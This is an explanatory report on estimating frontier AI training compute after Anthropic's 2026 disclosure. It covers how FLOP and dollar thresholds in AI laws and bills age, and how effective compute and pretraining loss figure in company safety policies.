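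Epoch AI tested the method of estimating training compute from benchmark scores by hiding the known compute of several models and estimating it. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, the method gave 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP, when the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24. Its estimates can also be too low. For GPT-4.5, it gave 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, less than a third of Epoch AI's later estimate.

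Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* notes that Anthropic priced its Mythos model at about five times the price of its predecessor, and takes this as some evidence that the model was about five times larger. This inference is uncertain because a company can charge more for a better model whatever it costs to run. Estimating training compute from model size adds more uncertainty. If Anthropic trained a model five times larger on the same amount of text, it would need five times the FLOP. If it also used five times as much text, as the 2022 rule for balancing model size and text recommends, it would need 25 times the FLOP.

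On December 4, 2026, Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train. He added that many had taken considerably less and that public estimates had typically been too high. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said the same on social media and used it to argue for a lower legal threshold. McCandlish acknowledged that publishing the information had a competitive downside, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

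### How one outside estimate changed

Vladimir Nesov, the commenter on backslashN's post who had estimated the compute of the Claude Opus 4 models, explained which of his assumptions he changed after the announcement. He had worked backward from the price of using the models, assuming a profit margin to get the cost of producing each token, and so the chip time per token. He then assumed how fully the chips are used to get the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and assumed an amount of training text per parameter to get the training compute.

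| Quantity | Earlier estimate | Revised estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Utilisation when running the model | 60% to 70% | About 40% |
| Parameters used per token | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per parameter used | 120 | 60 |
| Number format in training | 8-bit | 16-bit |
| Training FLOP, from the standard formula | 3.0 × 10^26 | 7.3 × 10^25 |
| Equivalent hardware | 50,000 H100s | 25,000 H100s |

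The FLOP row follows from the rows above it. Training takes 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so a model with 650 billion parameters and 120 training tokens per parameter needs 6 × 120 × (6.5 × 10^11)^2 = 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP. Because the parameter count is squared, a model 1.44 times smaller needs 2.1 times less compute. Also halving the training tokens per parameter makes the total reduction 4.2-fold.

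The revised total is below Anthropic's limit, but this doesn't confirm it, because Nesov chose the new assumptions to fit the limit. Other combinations, such as a smaller model trained on more text, could give the same total. The announcement ruled out his original estimate for any model it covered, but it didn't show which assumption was wrong.

Nesov also applied the correction to Anthropic's next large model, whose pretraining the company has postponed to January 2027. He had expected a run of that generation to take about 6 × 10^27 FLOP at 8 bits and now expects about 1.5 × 10^27 at 16 bits. That is still at least 15 times what most of the 2026 models took, so the disclosure is weak evidence that Anthropic will keep its runs small.

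### What Anthropic left out

Kaplan said "most", and Anthropic gave no total for any single model. Nesov thinks the statement is consistent with Mythos, Fable and perhaps Opus 5.5, the company's strongest models of 2026, having used more than 10^26 FLOP. If so, an outside estimate of 3 × 10^26 FLOP for one of them could still be right. The statement is also consistent with the figure of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP for Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model.

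The limit includes post-training, but it applies to a single training run. If Anthropic trained some of the models on the outputs of a larger one, the larger model's run need not count towards the smaller models' totals. Nesov suspects that Opus 4.8 was trained partly on outputs from Mythos. If so, a company without access to Mythos could need much more than 10^26 FLOP to produce an equivalent of Opus 4.8.

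The size of the error in the earlier estimates is therefore known only for some models, and only as a minimum. Nesov's figure for the Opus 4 models was at least three times too high if they fall under the limit. Anyone who had extended the trend in the largest runs would have been further off. That trend implied 4 × 10^27 FLOP for November 2026, at least 40 times what most of that year's Claude models used. Epoch AI's projection of about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 could still prove right, because it covers every developer, but Anthropic will have contributed fewer of them than outsiders assumed.

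The error also affects estimates of algorithmic progress, which compare the compute of newer and older models that perform equally well. Suppose a study covers two years and finds that efficiency improved 3× a year, or ninefold in total. If its compute estimates for the newest models were three times too high, the true improvement would be 27-fold, or 5.2× a year. Researchers who had inferred Claude's compute from its scores would have underestimated this progress.

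### Algorithms in the final run and compute in the laboratory

Kaplan attributes the low totals to algorithmic progress, which he says has accounted for most of the recent growth in models' capabilities. He thinks that as research becomes more productive, a developer could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in a single run, even if it put no limits on its internal research.

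Anthropic's published capability data fit his account but cannot prove it. Radar Digital reported that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had practically the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index, so something other than better pretraining produced the gains. The cause could have been better reinforcement learning methods, more compute for reinforcement learning or better training tasks, and separating these would require FLOP totals that Anthropic keeps private.

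Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are consistent because a laboratory needs computing power to find better algorithms, generate synthetic text and develop reinforcement learning tasks, whatever the size of its final run. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company's spending on computing and infrastructure reached an annual rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI's spending was growing about 3× a year. A run of 10^26 FLOP, at about $225 million, would be only 0.6% of $40 billion, although much of Anthropic's spending goes to serving customers.

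Experiments may also explain why its research has sped up. METR attributed 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that this gives too little credit to the extra computing power that researchers needed to test their ideas. He uses a model in which the speed of software progress is proportional to:

(research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

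In this model, quadrupling R&D compute with no change in labour makes progress about 1.9 times faster (4^0.45). That is close to the twofold acceleration METR found, although nobody outside Anthropic knows whether its research compute grew as fast as its total spending. Tadepalli calculates that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration once the growth in compute is included. The exponents are assumptions, and he says the main result does not depend on this equation.

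If he is right, forecasters who conclude from Anthropic's disclosure that compute no longer matters would be repeating the GPT-5 mistake. FLOP per run can stay flat while a lab's total compute grows several-fold a year.

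## How legal thresholds in FLOP and dollars age

Lawmakers also treat the size of a training run as a sign of what a model can do. Most of their laws and bills apply to models trained with more than 10^26 or 10^25 FLOP, and a few apply to models that cost more than $100 million to train. These thresholds stay the same while chips get cheaper and algorithms improve. A FLOP threshold covers more companies every year, but it also misses more models that are as capable as the ones lawmakers had in mind. A dollar threshold exempts larger and larger runs.

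### Thresholds since 2023

In October 2023, the Biden administration set a compute threshold of 10^26 operations in Executive Order 14110. No model had yet passed it. Developers planning a larger run had to notify the government, report how they protected the model from theft and share the results of safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, a month before the release of Grok 3, the first model to pass 10^26.

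The EU AI Act of 2024 has a threshold ten times lower, and presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model. It can contest the presumption by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones.

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost of more than $100 million. SB 53, which became law a year later, kept the FLOP threshold and dropped the cost test. Its codified text, published by Counsel Stack, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". The law's strictest rules apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

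New York's RAISE Act originally had a $100 million cost test too, and covered distilled models. Amendments in March 2026 replaced both provisions with California's wording, according to *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, a commentary from the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank. Illinois has adopted the same definition.

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a discussion draft in the US House of Representatives. It uses the 10^26 threshold and, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out, adds a revenue test that the state laws do not apply to ordinary frontier developers. In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a successor, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill went to committee the day it was introduced. The bill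 will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in January 2027.

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office describes the FRONTIER Act's three tiers. Any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP would have to publish a report on the model's capabilities and risks. Larger developers would also need a public safety framework and a yearly audit. The largest would have to hire a licensed outside organisation to assess them continuously. The bill would override the closely related parts of the California, New York and Illinois laws.

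Another bipartisan bill from July 2026 sets its threshold in dollars alone. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to slow or shut down a model that cost $100 million or more to train, as James (2026) reports in *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*.

The lowest American threshold comes from a developer, Anthropic. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes rules for companies that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. In October, Politico published a leaked bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, described the draft as the framework's ideas in legislative language (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft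 Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

| Rule | Status | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (US, 2023) | Revoked | 10^26 FLOP |
| AI Act (EU, 2024) | In force | 10^25 FLOP |
| SB 1047 (California, 2024) | Vetoed | 10^26 FLOP and $100 million training cost |
| SB 53 (California, 2025) | In force | 10^26 FLOP; stricter rules above $500 million in annual revenue |
| RAISE Act, as amended (New York), and SB 315 (Illinois) | Enacted | As in California |
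| Great American AI Act (US, June 2026) | Discussion draft | 10^26 FLOP and a revenue test |
| FRONTIER Act (US, July 2026) | In committee | 10^26 FLOP; stricter rules above $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years, and again above $5 billion and $10 billion |
| Shutdown bill (US, July 2026) | Proposed | $100 million training cost |
| Anthropic's framework (June 2026) | Proposed | 10^25 FLOP, and $500 million in yearly AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly AI research spending |

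Even specialists sometimes misstate the unit. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of these laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, spells out "FLOPs" as operations per second, which is a speed. The 2023 order did include a speed threshold, 10^20 FLOP per second, but it applied to computing clusters.

### Which operations count

Two laws with the same threshold can cover different models, because they count different parts of training. A recital of the EU AI Act counts pretraining, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. The 2023 US order left out synthetic data generation. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act count the original run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification.

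*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, recommended counting only pretraining compute. At the time, fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pretraining, and at most about 14% in the cases they knew of, so including it would have changed the total little. It would also have forced regulators to measure a model again every time someone adapted it. Reinforcement learning now uses so much more compute that this advice is out of date. But adding its FLOP to the total only partly solves the problem. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pretraining can be equivalent to a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute, far more than their share of the FLOP would suggest.

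Distillation leaves a larger gap. If a regulator counts only the compute used to train Meta's Llama 4 Maverick itself, the model falls well below the European threshold and escapes the presumption of systemic risk, even though Meta distilled it from Behemoth, a larger model that exceeds the threshold. New York's original bill addressed distillation directly, but the 2026 amendments removed that provision.

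The wording also matters for companies that adapt other people's models. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to pass the threshold. A start-up that downloads a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and fine-tunes it with 10^22 FLOP has used only the 10^22 itself, so it should fall outside the definition.

### What happens to a fixed FLOP threshold

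If algorithms improve 3× a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold in log 10 / log 3 = 2.1 years, or in 1.3 years at 6× a year. After that drop, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take only 10^25, so a law with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would not cover a new, equally capable model.

The cost of reaching the threshold falls too. If a dollar buys 1.49× as much computing each year, a run of fixed size costs a third less each year. The table shows this decline for a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, starting from the cost of about $225 million calculated earlier.

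| Age of the threshold | FLOP for the original capability, algorithms improving 3× | FLOP for the original capability, algorithms improving 6× | Cost of a run of 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 1.0 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^26 | $225 million |
| 1 year | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 | $151 million |
| 2 years | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | $101 million |
| 3 years | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 | $68 million |

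The 10^26 threshold is more than three years old. At these rates, a model that would have taken 10^26 FLOP to train with October 2023 methods now takes about 3 × 10^24, or 4 × 10^23 in the faster case. Both are also below the European threshold.

Other evidence suggests that a threshold could age faster or slower than this. The catch-up rate is the better guide to how soon equally capable models fall below the threshold. At MIRI's median of 16× a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold in ten months. Forethought estimates that efficiency doubles every 13 months for runs of fixed size, which implies a tenfold fall in about three and a half years.

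Investors took DeepSeek-V3 for a rival to the best American models, but its training compute was only about a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. The model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the standard formula gives 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026), an article for the digest of the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, predicts that more efficient training will make FLOP thresholds less relevant to regulators' goals.

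Companies can reach a threshold sooner by training in a lower-precision number format, because the American definitions count operations regardless of precision. A developer that switched from 16-bit to 8-bit training on Nvidia's Rubin could perform 10^26 operations for less than a quarter of the cost if utilisation stayed the same.

### What happens to a fixed dollar threshold

A dollar threshold, by contrast, allows larger training runs over time. At 4.5 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, $100 million buys 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP, and two years later it buys 10^26 FLOP. Because algorithms also improve, the effective compute that a company can use without crossing the threshold rises 4.5-fold to 9-fold a year.

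Adjusting the threshold for inflation does not slow this drift. Epoch AI's 49% growth rate for computing per dollar is already adjusted for inflation, so the amount of computing that an indexed threshold can buy grows at that rate. Without indexing, the amount grows a few percentage points more slowly because of rising prices.

SB 1047 would have covered only models that exceeded both 10^26 FLOP and $100 million in training cost. At first, the FLOP threshold would have decided which models were covered, because a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $225 million. After about two years of cheaper chips, that run would cost less than $100 million, and the dollar threshold would decide instead. The smallest covered run would then grow by about half each year, so a year later a company could train a model with 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP and stay exempt.

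Whether a model crosses a dollar threshold also depends on the accounting method. GPT-4 falls below a $100 million threshold if the law counts only the amortised cost of the final run, and above it if the law counts the whole development. DeepSeek-V3's cost is one-eighteenth of that threshold if the law counts rented chip-hours, and just above it if the law counts the purchase of the cluster. SB 1047 avoided this ambiguity by specifying the market price of cloud computing, which is the rental method.

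The FRONTIER Act's spending test favours companies that rent chips over those that buy them. It counts what a developer pays for AI development, even if its accounts spread the cost over several years. In the GPT-4.5 example, buying the cluster costs $3.4 billion, enough to reach the $1 billion threshold at once, while renting the same chips for the training run costs $350 million. The difference may be smaller in practice, because only spending attributable to AI development counts and companies usually also use their clusters to serve customers.

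### How many models will cross each line

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that 103 to 306 models will have passed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 will have passed 10^26 (90% intervals). They also forecast that each year will add more models than the one before.

Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to the Center for Data Innovation. Growth of about 1.9× a year between those dates gives roughly 106 models at the end of 2028, which is inside Kumar and Manning's range. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because both forecasts extend similar trends in training compute. If developers follow Anthropic and improve their models without larger runs, both forecasts will be too high.

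Kumar and Manning also tested a threshold that moves with the frontier, covering any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far. Their median forecast is that it would cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. A regulator that can examine about 15 models a year would therefore find a relative threshold much easier to manage than a fixed one.

The number of models above a threshold is a poor guide to the number of companies it covers, because a large developer may train several such models in a year. A company that already has to publish a safety framework can apply most of it to its next model, so the burden of a low threshold falls mainly on companies that it catches for the first time.

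### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler accept that FLOP is only a crude guide to risk, but argue that regulators need some way to decide which models to examine and that no alternative works as early or as easily. A developer can estimate a run's compute before it starts, when there is no model to test yet. A cloud provider can confirm the amount of compute without learning how the model works. Training cost also rises with compute, so a high threshold spares small developers.

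They would use the threshold to trigger notification, evaluation and risk assessment, and base the developer's required safeguards on the results. A false positive then means only some testing and paperwork for the developer. Missing a model that falls under the threshold is a more serious error, because nothing later in the process would catch it. This argument favours a low threshold with light initial duties, so it supports the EU's approach more than a high threshold with strict rules.

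In its essay with writers from a Google DeepMind policy newsletter, Epoch AI raises three problems with using FLOP even as a filter. One is that a FLOP of reasoning training can add far more capability than a FLOP of pretraining, as the gap between GPT-4o and o1 showed. GPT-4o's scores would hardly have changed if OpenAI had used the same FLOP for more pretraining.

The essay also argues that laws omit some of the compute that makes models better, such as the compute for distillation and reward models. OpenAI researchers credited reward models with much of their success at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The essay's last point is that capability depends on what users attach to a finished model. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, makes the underlying model a much better programmer without additional training by giving it access to files and other software.

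According to the essay, updating the threshold would be enough if better pretraining algorithms were the only change. It isn't enough when the training recipe also changes, because nobody has a reliable way to convert a FLOP of one kind of training into a FLOP of another. The essay still supports using a compute threshold to decide which models deserve scrutiny, since the most capable ones will probably continue to come from developers that spend heavily on compute. It suggests adding capability tests and rules for particular uses or whole organisations.

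Low-compute models are a more serious problem for international agreements that would limit AI by monitoring large clusters. backslashN worried that Anthropic's disclosure undermines such agreements, because some proposals assume that dangerous models require clusters too large to hide. At 25% utilisation, a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 52,000 H100s, while one of 10^25 FLOP takes about 5,200. Inspectors would find it much harder to account for every cluster of the smaller size.

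### The dispute over 10^25

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, has led the opposition to Anthropic's lower threshold. In an October post quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he asked whether 10^25 FLOP was still the frontier and predicted that the draft bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On November 30, he argued that the threshold is about one-hundredth of the roughly 10^27 FLOP used to train leading models. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his view that the rules would favour established laboratories because compliance costs a small company about as much as a large one.

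His figure for the frontier is plausible for the very largest runs. The largest run known to Epoch AI is Grok 4, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and a commenter on the LessWrong post *My picture of the present in AI* estimated that Anthropic's Mythos was among the first models large enough to make good use of 10^27. But the comparison with the largest runs is misleading about capability, because some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 took less than 10^26, according to Kaplan. Those models used less than ten times the proposed threshold, and some may have used only a few times as much.

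Sacks's argument about cost is stronger. A run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $22 million now and would cost about $10 million in two years. Many start-ups could afford that, and they would have to comply with a law that had only a FLOP test. Anthropic's framework, however, covers only companies that also have $500 million in annual AI revenue or $1 billion in annual research spending. A company that meets the spending test could pay for more than 40 runs of 10^25 FLOP a year, so it is not a small start-up.

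Dario Amodei had answered a similar charge in August, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). He said that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down the leading companies and give smaller competitors an advantage, and that many of the rules it has supported exempt companies below some level of revenue or spending. That leaves Sacks's claim about what will happen "eventually". Adjusting the revenue test for inflation doesn't account for the growth of the AI industry, and in a few years many companies far from the frontier could earn $500 million from AI.

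Anthropic's position has changed. When it endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it called 10^26 FLOP an acceptable starting point but warned that some powerful models might escape the threshold. In a December 2026 statement reported by IT之家, Sam McCandlish argued for a lower threshold because recent gains have come largely from better algorithms, and AI systems that do research may speed those gains up. He also said that reliance on 10^26 had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside the rules.

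McCandlish thinks Anthropic trains models more efficiently than most other developers, so he expects a lower threshold to affect it more. Nobody outside the labs can check that comparison. Anthropic would have more models to report on, which makes it harder to see the proposal as just an attempt to burden competitors. But a company of its size can afford those reports far more easily than a new competitor can.

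A bill with a low threshold can still be weak. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the leaked draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, despite its wider reach. Under the draft, outside evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before blocking a model. The department could not set its own standard for a safe model, so tougher rules would need a new act of Congress. Anthropic has promised to revise parts of the text.

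### Adjusting the threshold

LawAI, a legal research institute, told California's working group on frontier AI that a threshold can become too broad and too narrow at the same time, which makes some way of updating it essential. The existing laws and bills differ widely on who may do so:

- The European Commission can amend the EU threshold itself, up or down, to reflect better algorithms and hardware.
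- California reviews its definition every year, but the legislature has to make any change.
- A 2025 federal bill with a threshold of 10^26 would have let the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition, which would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution, as Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes.
- The FRONTIER Act lets an official in the Commerce Department raise the threshold but not lower it, as *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out.

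The FRONTIER Act bars the official from lowering the threshold, which conflicts with the bill's other instructions. The official must take algorithmic efficiency into account and choose a level that covers the models and developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, and better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold. The bill requires a review only every two years. In that time, the effective compute available just under a fixed FLOP threshold grows 9-fold if algorithms improve 3× a year and 36-fold if they improve 6×.

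Even with more flexible powers, regulators would face a hard choice between lowering the threshold and raising it. To keep covering the same capability, they would have to lower it from 10^26 to 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP within three years if the compute needed for that capability fell 3× a year. With chips also getting cheaper, a run at the new threshold would cost only about $2.5 million, and the rules would reach universities and small companies. To keep the number of covered models steady, regulators would have to raise the threshold as the largest runs grew. If those runs grew 5× a year, it would be above 10^28 FLOP after three years.

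Whether a threshold should rise or fall over time depends on what makes a model dangerous. If the worry is that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, the danger remains when better models come out, so the threshold should fall. Heim and Koessler add that the threshold could rise again if experience shows that covered models pose little risk or if society becomes better at withstanding attacks. If the worry is about unfamiliar abilities, which appear first in the newest models, a threshold that rises with the frontier makes more sense.

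A relative threshold is hard to apply too, because regulators need to know the size of the largest training run, which developers have mostly kept secret. It also works badly when the best models are not the largest. With Grok 4 as the reference, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and some of Anthropic's strong models of 2026 might fall below it.

Revenue and spending tests exclude small companies, so regulators can lower the FLOP threshold without catching them. A test of total research spending also reflects how laboratories now work, since a company can spend billions on experiments while keeping each final run small. But a small developer can still produce a dangerous model. For example, a company that distilled a leading model and released the result for free might fall below every financial threshold in the table.

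The remaining option is to test capability directly. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation work with companies on a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. It sees the EU AI Act as a partial example because the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. Anthropic's framework also allows for a later capability threshold if the FLOP needed to train a dangerous model keep falling.

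California came close to writing effective compute into law. An early version of SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and any model that performed as well with less. Astral Codex Ten reported objections that the text did not specify which benchmarks would decide equal performance. The final bill dropped the clause. A legal test of capability would still have to specify the tasks, and it would also have to fix the token budget, because AISI found that a twentyfold larger budget can make a model's time horizon seven times longer.

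Capability tests also come too late to replace a compute threshold entirely. A developer can run them only once it has at least a partly trained model, which it may already be using internally. A low FLOP threshold could trigger early notice, with capability tests triggering the stricter duties, and together they would cover the periods before and after a model can be tested. However, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would have been too high to give early notice of DeepSeek-V3.

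## Limits set in effective compute or pretraining loss

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote effective compute into their safety policies before any legislature considered it. Each promised to repeat its tests for dangerous capabilities whenever effective compute had risen by a set factor, and all three have since rewritten that promise. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic began debating a limit set in pretraining loss instead.

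### Safety tests triggered by effective compute

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 committed the company to test for the next level of dangerous capabilities after every fourfold rise in effective compute, including during training, and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. OpenAI's draft Preparedness Framework, published that December, called for tests after every twofold rise in effective compute or major algorithmic breakthrough. In its Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold rise and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

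Developers reach a trigger set in effective compute sooner than the same trigger set in FLOP, because better algorithms also increase effective compute. The table shows how long each factor takes at the growth rates given earlier.

| Trigger | Plain FLOP, growing 5× a year | Effective compute, growing 15× a year | Effective compute, growing 30× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× (OpenAI) | 5.2 months | 3.1 months | 2.4 months |
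| 4× (Anthropic) | 10.3 months | 6.1 months | 4.9 months |
| 6× (Google DeepMind) | 13.4 months | 7.9 months | 6.3 months |

The companies moved away from these numbers within about a year and a half. Anthropic's October 2024 revision kept the fourfold figure but tied it to performance on automated tests in risky subjects, and lengthened the interval for fine-tuning gains from three months to six. Its third version, in February 2026, relies on risk reports that the company publishes every few months. In its February 2025 revision, Google DeepMind promises to test its most powerful models regularly but gives no number. OpenAI's April 2025 revision applies to every frontier model that the company plans to release, so the company no longer has to calculate whether effective compute has doubled.

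### Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the fourfold trigger

In June 2024, Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more capable than Claude 3 Opus, its best earlier model, but had not reached the fourfold threshold in effective compute for the full set of tests. It ran safety tests anyway. Outsiders could not check the effective compute claim because Anthropic did not publish either model's FLOP, the efficiency gain between them, or its method of calculation.

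Epoch AI's estimates suggest that Sonnet may have been close to triggering the tests. They put Opus at 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP and Sonnet at 3.6 × 10^25, or 2.25 times as much. Anthropic released the models three and a half months apart. If algorithms improved 3× a year, effective compute rose about 3.1×, and at 6× a year it rose 3.8×. At 10× a year it rose 4.4×, and Sonnet should have triggered the tests. The FLOP estimates are uncertain by a factor of two or more, so this calculation can't show whether Anthropic was right.

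A company could also define effective compute in more than one way. It could use the compute an older recipe would need to match the new model's loss. Or it could measure the new recipe's gain in runs that balance model size and training text well, then multiply any later run's FLOP by that gain. The two definitions give different values for overtrained models, which are small models trained on far more text than the best balance calls for. Developers make them because small models cost less to run.

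In the 2022 loss formula by Hoffmann and colleagues, a run of 10^25 FLOP reaches its lowest loss with about 150 billion parameters and 11 trillion tokens. A run with a quarter of the parameters and four times the tokens takes the same FLOP, but the reducible part of its loss is about 10% higher. A balanced run could match that loss with 5.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The overtrained run therefore has 1.8 times less effective compute than the balanced 10^25 FLOP run if the company measures by loss, but the same amount if it measures by FLOP and a multiplier. A new model could be at 2.8× by loss and 5× by FLOP and a multiplier, which are on either side of Anthropic's trigger. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost customers a fifth as much as Opus, so it may well have been a smaller, overtrained model.

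A company's estimate of its effective compute also depends on the size of the experiments it uses to measure efficiency gains. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which a mixture-of-experts design improves efficiency 1.1× at 10^20 FLOP and 4× at 10^25. A company that measured the gain in small experiments would add 10% to its effective compute. If it measured at full scale, the same change would be enough to require the full tests. Davidson guesses that companies measure their progress every few months, which would keep the experiments reasonably close to current scale.

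### Converting loss to effective compute

The definition based on loss works by running a scaling law backwards. For a fixed recipe with parameters and text in balance, the removable part of the loss shrinks roughly as a power of compute:

L − E = k / C^a

Here C is training compute, E is the floor that no amount of training removes, and k and a are constants fitted to experiments. Solving for compute gives the factor by which the old recipe would have to scale up to match a new loss:

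rise in effective compute = ((old L − E) / (new L − E))^(1/a)

Suppose a new model's removable loss is 10% lower, so the ratio in the formula is 1 / 0.9 = 1.11. With an exponent of 0.05, effective compute rises by a factor of 1.11^20, or about 8×. With an exponent of 0.1, the factor is 1.11^10, or about 3×. Under OpenAI's old trigger, the 8× rise would have required three rounds of tests and the 3× rise only one.

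Small exponents are normal for language models. The 2020 scaling-law study fitted an exponent of about 0.05 with no floor, while the 2022 formula implies about 0.15 for the loss above its floor in a run of 10^25 FLOP. The exponent depends on the floor, because a higher assumed floor leaves less removable loss, which then shrinks faster in the fit. Combining the exponent from one study with the floor from another therefore gives a meaningless answer.

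### OpenAI's loss figures

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI published the log-perplexity (another name for pretraining loss) of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5. Raschka explains that researchers calculate it by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then averaging over all the tokens. OpenAI measured every model on the same text, drawn from its own codebase and held out from training.

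GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). GPT-4.5 scored 0.876 and GPT-6.2 Astra 0.761. Undoing the logarithm gives the geometric average probability each model assigned to the correct next token, which was about 37% for GPT-3.5 and about 47% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

The formula above should convert those losses into effective compute, but the result depends almost entirely on the exponent and the floor. The table applies the formula to the fall in loss from GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra.

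| Assumed exponent | Assumed floor | Rise in effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 4× |
| 0.05 | 0 | 17× |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 38× |
| 0.0165, fitted to GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 | 0 | About 5,000× |

The last row uses OpenAI's own models. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 took ten times as many FLOP as GPT-4, but the loss fell only from 0.91 to 0.876, which implies a very small exponent if nothing else changed. A 5,000-fold rise in effective compute in under two years is hard to believe. Most likely the GPT-4 comparison is distorted, or a power law fitted to web text does not carry over to OpenAI's code. Anthropic's old rule would have required one round of tests for the first row and six for the last.

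Raschka would like to see the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, which OpenAI has not published. Outsiders could use it to fit the exponent, at least for models that share a recipe.

### METR's reading of the 2026 break

Two days after the release, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two connected straight lines to the loss figures. On this fit, which excluded an unreleased internal model, loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times faster. The paper also discussed how to interpret the break and what further data would help. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the biological anchors forecast, now works at METR.

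Forecasts depend heavily on whether the new slope lasts. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities once loss reaches roughly 0.68 to 0.7. From GPT-6.2 Astra's loss of 0.761, OpenAI would reach that range in the second quarter of 2027 at the new pace, and between mid-2029 and mid-2030 at the old one.

gw (2026), a LessWrong commenter, disputes in *gw's Shortform* that the break shows a new trend. gw points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described the model that arrived around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the company fixed its pretraining problems, applied a backlog of ordinary improvements, and then scaled up quickly on computing power it already had. gw considers this the default explanation and thinks METR was wrong to leave it out.

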